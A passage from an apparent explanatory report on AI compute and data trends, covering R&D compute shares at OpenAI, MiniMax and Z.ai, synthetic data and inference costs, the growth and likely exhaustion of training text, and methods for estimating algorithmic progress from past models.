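Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026:

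| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three shares are rough estimates. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents dated September 2024, so the last quarter is projected. Spreading the research expense over four years would also lower OpenAI's share to about 7%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be at least 12.2%. Z.ai's disclosure covers computing bought from other companies but not work on its own machines, so its true share is probably lower. These errors are too small to change the finding that final training runs took a minority of R&D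 spending.

Final training runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, since experiments use chips less efficiently. If final runs achieved 30% utilisation and all other work 15%, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

A company behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, because it can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If the explanation is right, the compute used in such a company's final training run is a poor guide to how much compute it took to discover the method.

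### Synthetic data

Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. If the older model has N_old parameters and the new one N_new, the ratio of operations for generation to operations for training is

2 × N_old / (6 × N_new) = N_old / (3 × N_new)

If an older model with 300 billion active parameters writes the training data for a new model with 30 billion, writing the data takes 3.3 times as many operations as training on it. If the developer keeps only one text in four, it takes 13 times as many. An analyst who calculates the new model's training compute as 6ND leaves out the operations used to write the data.

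Epoch AI asks whether a new model's training compute figure should also include the compute used to train the older model that supplied data for it. Including it would give a fuller account of what the new model required. But one large model can supply data for many smaller ones and also serve users, so adding its full training compute to each smaller model's figure would count the same operations several times.

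None of the three companies' figures separates synthetic data from other R&D. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will eventually use 20% of its compute to generate data, 35% for experiments, and 20% each for training runs and outside customers. These shares come from a scenario, not from measurements.

### Running the finished model

Running a trained model, called inference, takes 2N operations per token. Its total compute equals that of pre-training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3-70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens.

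Inference compute also affects how well a model performs. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers uses 40 times as much compute as one that writes 500, and longer reasoning often produces better answers to hard problems. Two models with the same training compute can differ in ability because one uses more compute per answer. Capability scores have risen faster since reasoning models appeared, but Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning and more inference compute arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

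Serving users took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. It took roughly half of the company's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These figures probably leave out what Microsoft spends on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Anthropic's spending has instead shifted away from serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and that at most 27% of it went to serving those customers, compared with up to 44% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that free access took up to $640 million more, leaving at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute, but says customers wanted more than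 it could supply, so the low share for serving partly reflects a shortage of chips. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts compute spending for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Some inference compute also contributes to R&D, as when Anthropic's staff use Claude to write research code that helps produce the next model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this work with access to internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the speedup and attributed about 80%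 of it to the use of AI in research, though it called that share very uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, much of Anthropic's recent progress came from compute that figures for final training runs do not include.

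### Other ways to measure compute

Epoch AI has built or suggested several measures that cover more than the final run. Each needs data that developers seldom publish in full:

| Measure | What it covers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute including synthetic data | The final run and the older models that wrote its data | Size of each older model, tokens generated and discarded |
| R&D compute spending | Final runs, experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data | Company accounts that separate R&D from serving |
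| Chips in use | All R&D and inference | Power capacity, types of chip, rental contracts |
| Inference Performance Index | How well hardware runs finished models | Chip speed, memory, communication between chips |

Company accounts are the best source for R&D spending, and Denain and Wu expect more to become available as large developers list on stock exchanges. Converting dollars into FLOP still requires assumptions about prices and utilisation.

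OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents in use. OpenAI's total compute thus kept growing about fourfold a year, even as it released GPT-5, which used less training compute than its predecessor.

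Epoch AI's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025 are these:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

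The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products. OpenAI's chips running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 44 times the estimate for training Grok 4. Actual utilisation is probably lower, since inference and experiments keep chips less busy than a large training run does.

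H100-equivalents compare chips by their arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to inference. When a chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, faster memory and better links between chips can let it generate more tokens without any increase in FLOP/s. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, accounts for both. Using the index and chip sales data, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The difference also matters for training, because reinforcement learning spends much of its chip time generating text.

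## How training datasets have grown

The largest disclosed datasets for language models grew about 2.5× a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released a year later, used only slightly more data than Llama 4. Epoch AI researchers estimate that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens, and forecast in 2024 that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

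### What counts as a datapoint

Dataset size is normally the number of distinct examples. An example is an image for vision models, a timestep for game-playing systems, and a word or token for language models, so sizes are comparable only within one field.

Even for language, the unit varies. Our World in Data defines it as a token in one passage and a word in another, and a token averages about 0.8 English words. Epoch AI's table of language datasets mixes the two. It lists 1.5 trillion datapoints for Llama 2-7B and 2.0 trillion for Llama 2-70B, although Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens. The lower figure matches 2 trillion tokens converted to words at 0.75 words per token. GPT-3's entry of 370 billion also looks like a word count, since Brown and colleagues list sources totalling about 499 billion tokens. The entry for Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is in tokens. The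 table lists 16 trillion, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion.

Other entries, such as Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, are counts of the tokens processed in training. These inconsistencies have little effect on a trend spanning many orders of magnitude, but switching from words to tokens partway through a series adds as much as a third to the apparent growth.

### Growth rates and the largest datasets

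An early estimate of dataset growth was much lower than the current one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) used a doubling time of 15.8 months for language datasets and 41.5 months for image datasets, or growth of 1.7× and 1.2× a year (about 0.2 and 0.1 OOM). Epoch AI's current estimate for language datasets is 3.7× a year.

The older language rate comes from 79 models going back to 1990, while Epoch AI's current table starts in 2010 and includes the very large datasets of 2023 to 2025. The mix of models also changed. In 2017 the median language model in the table had a dataset of 2 million words, because many researchers still tested new designs on small standard collections of text. By 2024 the median was 7.6 trillion words, which is growth of almost 9× a year. Over the same period, the largest dataset of the year grew from 130 billion to 18 trillion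 words, or only 2.0× a year. A line fitted to all the models reflects both the growth of the largest datasets and the disappearance of small ones, so 3.7× a year is too high a rate for forecasting the largest datasets.

The next table shows some of the main models. The data in all but the last row come from Epoch AI. The last row is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for which the news site The Decoder reports 33 trillion tokens and NVIDIA (2026) gives the release date.

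| Model | Developer | Released | Dataset size (words or tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | OpenAI | March 2023 | 4.9 × 10¹² |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
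| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 3.0 × 10¹³ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3.3 × 10¹³ |

From GPT-3 to Llama 4, the increase is

3.0 × 10¹³ / 3.7 × 10¹¹ ≈ 81

in 4.9 years, and 81^(1/4.9) ≈ 2.5. Counting GPT-3's data in tokens lowers the rate to 2.3× a year.

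Datasets kept growing at about 2.5× per year until April 2025, when Qwen3's was 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's from a year earlier. Another year at 2.5× would have produced a dataset of 90 trillion tokens by April 2026, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's had 33 trillion. This suggests a slowdown, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek more than doubled its own dataset in the 16 months after DeepSeek-V3, and the American companies with the largest training runs don't publish their dataset sizes. V4-Pro also used about 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule, far less than those runs.

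Epoch AI's table lists one much larger dataset, 150 trillion datapoints for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but this figure is doubtful. The table lists only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day, and OpenAI published neither figure. The larger model uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token, and dividing its estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 6 × 5.1 billion gives 160 trillion tokens, close to the listed figure. Epoch AI therefore seems to have calculated the dataset size from the compute estimate, so any error in that estimate also affects the dataset size. If the estimate includes reinforcement learning, the calculation also counts that compute as training on new text. Ending the series with this model instead of Llama 4 would raise growth since GPT-3 from 2.5× to 3.2× a year.

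### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

Writing r for the number of tokens per parameter, the rule C = 6ND becomes

D = √(C × r / 6)

Training compute and the number of tokens per parameter have both grown. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, used about 168 times as much compute as GPT-3. If the number of tokens per parameter had stayed constant, this would have raised the total number of tokens 13-fold. But tokens per parameter also rose from 1.7 to about 104, which multiplied the total by another 7.8. Together, these changes account for the hundredfold increase from 300 billion tokens to 30 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the growth came from more compute and the rest from using more tokens per parameter.

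Part of the rise in training tokens per parameter brought models up to the Chinchilla ratio of about 20. Developers then went far beyond that ratio to make their models cheaper to run.

Llama 3-70B illustrates how this can reduce total compute. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the Chinchilla law and obtained A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, Meta could have reached the same predicted loss with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by training a model of 186 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens. It used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the smaller model it trained needs only 140 billion operations per token in use, instead of 372 billion. This saving offsets the extra 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training after about 11 trillion tokens of use, which is fewer than the model was trained on.

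The most profitable ratio also depends on how customers respond to price and quality. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer that divides a fixed amount of compute between training and serving, and chooses model size, data and price to maximise profit. If a 1% price cut raises demand by 1.1%, the best ratio stays close to 20 tokens per parameter. If it raises demand by 2%, the best ratio is about five times higher. If demand is even more sensitive to price, and also more sensitive to quality, the best ratio reaches about 100 times the Chinchilla ratio for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

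For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio also depends on which parameters one counts:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per parameter in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Llama 3-70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 |
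| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 36 trillion | 1,640 | 153 |

DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Its ratio of training tokens to parameters is 34 times the Chinchilla value of 20 if only active parameters are counted, and almost exactly equal to it if all parameters are counted. Hoffmann and colleagues derived that value from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so it does not show which count is right for newer designs like V4-Pro.

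### How much usable text there is

Villalobos and colleagues revised their paper in 2024 and estimated the supply of public human-written text in four steps:

1. They searched Google for 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, and used the number of results to estimate the size of Google's index. The median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
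2. At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, the index contains about 500 trillion tokens.
3. Most web text is too poor or repetitive to be useful. If developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, a middle value of 20% leaves 100 trillion tokens.
4. Developers can go over the same text several times. This has the same effect as having two to five times as much of it, and a middle value of 3.2 gives 320 trillion.

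Epoch AI estimates the stock of usable human-written web text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate counts text again when a model trains on it more than once, so it should be compared with the total tokens a model processes in training. The amount of distinct usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would be over a third of that if they were all distinct, human-written web text.

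The supply of text grows slowly. The size of Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average over the past decade, even though more people use the internet. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that broken links may remove old text about as fast as people write new text, or that Google deliberately limits the index.

Epoch AI combined two forecasts to project demand for training data. One continues the historical growth in dataset size. The other starts from projected training compute and assumes that developers train at the Chinchilla ratio. Under the second forecast, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Epoch AI expected in 2028. That is 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and compute growing 5× a year from Grok 4's release would reach it in mid-2028.

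The combined forecast has an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Uncertainty about the stock accounts for only part of this range, because if datasets grow 2.2× a year, a tenfold difference in the stock shifts the date by less than three years.

Using more tokens per parameter brings the date forward. At five times the Chinchilla ratio, a given compute budget requires √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much data, which is one year's growth. At 100 times the ratio, it requires ten times as much, or nearly three years' growth. Epoch AI puts the date at 2028 for training at the Chinchilla ratio, 2027 at five times the ratio and 2025 at 100 times.

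### How the forecasts compare with events

In the original 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues expected a shortage much sooner. They defined high-quality text as the kinds of material in the datasets developers were using: books, news, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and selected web pages. They estimated the amount of digitised books, papers and code, assumed that these make up 30–50% of a good dataset, and calculated a total stock of 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Projecting past growth, they expected developers to exhaust this stock in mid-2024 (90% interval mid-2023 to late 2025), lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

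Datasets reached the predicted size on time. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens (about 12 trillion words) passed the central estimate in April 2024, and Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens (about 29 trillion words) passed the top of the predicted range a year later. But developers did not run out of data, because the 2022 estimate of supply was much too low.

Epoch AI attributes the error to two later findings. Carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated collections do, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Models can also train on the same data more than once, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Together, these changes raise the original figure of about 10 trillion tokens to 100 to 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the increase to the new estimate. Fortune (2024) quoted Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the paper, as still seeing "a serious bottleneck" after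 the revision.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that developers had exhausted all human data for training and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's claim that the world had reached "peak data". Within four months of Musk's statement in January 2025, Meta and Alibaba had released models trained on about twice as much data as Llama 3, so he was wrong at least about how much data developers could assemble. Sutskever's claim fits the evidence better if it means that the supply of new text has stopped growing quickly.

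It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast. Qwen3's dataset is only 12% of the 300 trillion tokens. If the largest dataset grows 2.5× a year from there, it will reach 300 trillion in the second half of 2027. If it grows 1.5× a year, it will get there in 2030. Both dates fall inside the forecast interval. An undisclosed dataset that had kept growing 2.5× a year would contain about 140 trillion tokens in late 2026, already above the low estimate of the stock.

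### Repeated and synthetic text

The allowance for repetition comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and varied how often they reused the same data. They fitted the formula

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Training on U unique tokens and repeating them R times after the first pass is as useful as training once on D′ fresh tokens. The constant R*, which sets how quickly repeats lose value, is about 15.4. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the unique data, so little is lost by repeating it. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.6 times the unique data, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

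Later work suggests that this limit depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. They used a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, which reduces memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the best combination needed about one-fifth as much data as their baseline to reach the same loss. Their experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the benefit at trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

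Developers can also use a model to reword existing text. Moonshot tested this on knowledge-rich text for Kimi K2. A model trained on ten passes over the original text answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 29% for a model trained on one pass over each of ten rewordings. Rewording adds no facts, but it seems to help a model learn the content instead of the exact wording.

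Training on generated text can cause model collapse, in which rare material disappears first and small errors accumulate from one generation of models to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). Suppose a phrase appears once in a million tokens. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly and generates a million tokens has a 37% chance of never producing the phrase. If the phrase is missing, a second model trained only on that output can't learn it, and neither can later models trained in the same way.

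The danger of model collapse is greatest when generated text replaces human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding new data to it. Performance kept getting worse when the old data was replaced, but not when it was kept. Developers keep their human data and can discard bad outputs, so collapse is not a strong reason to expect synthetic data to fail, though it is a reason to be careful with web pages of unknown origin. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered automatically generated and templated pages out of V4's web data.

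Synthetic data is most useful when a program can check it, for example by running code or verifying a mathematical answer. In 2024 Epoch AI wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow fields of this kind. How far it can replace human text in fields without such checks is still uncertain.

### Other sources and larger models

Private text could roughly triple the raw supply, by Villalobos and colleagues' upper estimates. They put closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram at about 1,000 trillion tokens, instant messages at about the same, and the indexed web at up to 1,000 trillion. Access to all of the private text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows exponentially. Using it would also violate users' privacy, and the text belongs to competing companies and is often of poor quality. Licensing gives developers more limited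 access to data that isn't freely available, and DeepSeek lists licensed data among V4's sources.

Images and video are also plentiful, but their value to a language model is hard to measure. Villalobos and colleagues treated an image, or a second of video, as equivalent to 30 tokens of text. On that assumption, ten years of photographs come to a few hundred trillion tokens, and online video to about 1,000 trillion. The video estimate seems to contain an arithmetic error. A trillion seconds of YouTube video a year for ten years, at 30 tokens per second, makes 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion they give for YouTube. Correcting this would triple the total for video, but the 30-token figure is a rough compromise between 3 and several hundred.

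Some evidence suggests that training on other media improves performance on text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that training on text and images together improved performance on both, and that mixing in a smaller share of images early worked better than adding a larger share late. This supports using images as extra data but does not establish how much text they can replace.

If data ran short, developers could still enlarge their models. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, the best model trained on 300 trillion tokens has a size penalty of 0.011 and about the same data penalty. Making the model larger can remove only the size penalty. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but would require two to three orders of magnitude more compute. Progress could continue for three to six years at a falling rate,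 and for longer if developers used data more efficiently.

The stock of web text limits reinforcement learning less directly than pre-training, because the model generates its own attempts at each task. Moonshot, for example, used both real and synthetic environments for Kimi K2. Pre-training dataset figures exclude the data generated this way, so they can level off while a developer continues to generate more. The supply of varied tasks with reliable scoring may then become the limit.

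## How algorithmic progress is estimated from past models

Developers can report training compute and dataset size, but researchers can only infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models from different years. For language models, most central estimates are that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. The ranges around these estimates are much wider, from almost no progress to a factor of 200 a year.

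### The cheapest model at a fixed level

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance, find the first model that reached it, and track each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. The slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of compute against release date gives the rate of progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early estimate of algorithmic progress. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reimplemented popular image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a fall of 1.7× a year. They found faster progress in translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a fall of 3.9× a year.

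Ho and colleagues also tried the method on language models. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another 2019 model with similar performance, halved only every 14.9 months. Because the rate depended so much on the model chosen, they used a different method for their main result.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers newer models. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.) Its author, Aaron Scher, took compute estimates from Epoch AI and performance from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line for each level of the index:

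| Index score reached | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
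| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |

The median is 16× a year if it includes a few higher levels that have only one or two models each. Scher also calculated a weighted average of the levels in the table on the logarithmic scale, choosing the weights by his own judgement, and got 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

The higher figure depends heavily on the last row. The fitted line for a score of 45 falls about 300-fold in under seven months, which is equivalent to 30,000× per year. Without that row, the weighted average would be 25×, while the median would stay at about 16×. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth as much, by Epoch AI's estimates, although training had not become ten times more efficient in that week.

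Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that the results were due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which he considered inefficient models. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44× and an unchanged median. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but still thought a method that produced such different estimates at neighbouring levels was unreliable.

Errors in compute estimates can also bias this method. If the estimate for a model is much too low, the model looks like the most efficient yet and helps set the trend, while a model whose estimate is too high is usually left out of the trend. Early versions of Scher's analysis put progress at about 200× a year because of a few wrong entries in Epoch AI's database, which he then corrected.

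### Fitting an equation to many models

The alternative is to separate the effects of time and scale by fitting one equation to all the models, whatever their performance. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for more than 100 image-recognition models in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.4× to 8×.

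In 2024 Ho and colleagues extended the approach to language models. They collected results for over 400 models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank, but had enough information to use only 231. The main analysis includes at most three models from any one paper, which removes about 50 of those.

They start from the Chinchilla law and assume that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it does:

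N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (t − t₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (t − t₀))

Here t is the model's publication date in years, t₀ is a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which efficiency improves. Replacing N and D in the Chinchilla law with these effective quantities gives

loss = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α × g_N × (t − t₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β × g_D × (t − t₀))

If two models have the same size and amount of training data but the later one has a lower loss, the difference counts as algorithmic progress in the equation.

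The fit gives α = 0.068 and β = 0.040 for the exponents, and 0.004 and 0.036 for the products α × g_N and β × g_D. Dividing each product by its exponent gives

g_N = 0.004 / 0.068 ≈ 0.06

g_D = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90

Because compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, 0.96 a year. The compute needed for a fixed loss halves in the time that effective compute takes to double:

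halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) = 0.693 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years

That is 8.7 months. Refitting the equation to resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper's headline figure is 8 months, or 2.8× a year. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got a much wider range of 1.5× to 64× a year.

In the fitted rates, almost all progress comes from using data more efficiently, but neither rate is statistically significant on its own. In the resampled fits, one tends to be high when the other is low, so only their combined effect is reasonably well determined. The method also cannot separate gains from algorithms that learn more from the same text and gains from developers choosing better text.

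Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well each version, fitted to the remaining models, predicted the omitted one. The version above did well with E set to zero, because the data could not determine E. The ten best versions together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Allowing for differences in how models divide text into tokens gave 8.0 months. A rough calculation suggests that longer context may also have lowered loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

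If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 7.5 months, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000×. With a halving time of 8.4 months, it would be only 7,400×. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as 22,000× between any two models in their data, and they expect the benefits of some innovations to depend on scale. The estimate therefore does not imply that a developer in 2023 could match any 2014 model with 22,000 times less compute.

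They also used a version of the equation with an extra term for transformers. They estimated that switching to a transformer helped as much as using 7.2 times the compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

### Dividing the credit between scale and algorithms

When compute and algorithms both improve, their estimated contributions to performance depend on which one the analyst changes first. Suppose a model's perplexity falls from 100 to 20, but would have fallen only to 40 with more compute alone and to 60 with better algorithms alone. If compute is changed first, it accounts for 60 points of the drop and algorithms for the other 20. If algorithms are changed first, each accounts for 40.

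Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem by averaging over every possible order. In the example, scale gets (60 + 40) / 2 = 50 points out of 80, or 62.5%, and algorithms get 37.5%. Ho and colleagues had four factors (parameters, data, and the efficiency with which a model uses each), so they averaged over 24 orders. The results for some pairs of models are these:

| Earlier model | Later model | Scale | Algorithms |
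|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

Recurrent networks read text one token at a time, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an improved kind. Ho and colleagues summarise the shares as 60–95% for scale and 5–40% for algorithms. Algorithms have a smaller share in the later comparisons mainly because developers began increasing compute much faster around 2018. The rate of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change at the start of one year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020, it was always somewhat faster afterwards, but the difference was large only for 2017.

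Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of progress in image recognition to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data, a more even split than for language models. More than three-quarters of the algorithmic progress came from using compute more efficiently, the opposite of the pattern in language.

The shares of language-model progress attributed to algorithms and to compute also depend on measuring that progress in perplexity. From 2014 to 2023, physical compute grew about a million-fold, and algorithms contributed a further 22,000-fold gain in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for 42% of the growth in effective compute.

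### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Perplexity on old collections of text is a poor measure of what recent models can do, and newer benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the work, which Shah co-authored. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method, with continually updated data and different units.

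The method assigns each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

A model's benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, close to 0% when the benchmark is far too hard and close to 100% when it is far too easy. The slope sets how quickly the score rises in between.

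Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken all the same benchmarks. If one took benchmarks X and Y and another took Y and Z, their scores on Y place both on the same scale, and their scores on X and Z can then be used to estimate how hard those benchmarks are. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the 1,324 actual scores. The data cover 179 models, each with scores on at least four benchmarks.

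The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, which gives an expected WinoGrande score of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) ≈ 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives an expected score of 93%.

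A single number cannot describe every ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts, and on GeoBench, which uses images, they do worse. But the predictions are good for most benchmarks with enough data.

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

c = k × ln C + b

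Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimate k from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, so that differences in method do not affect it. Only three families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average is k = 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

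e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

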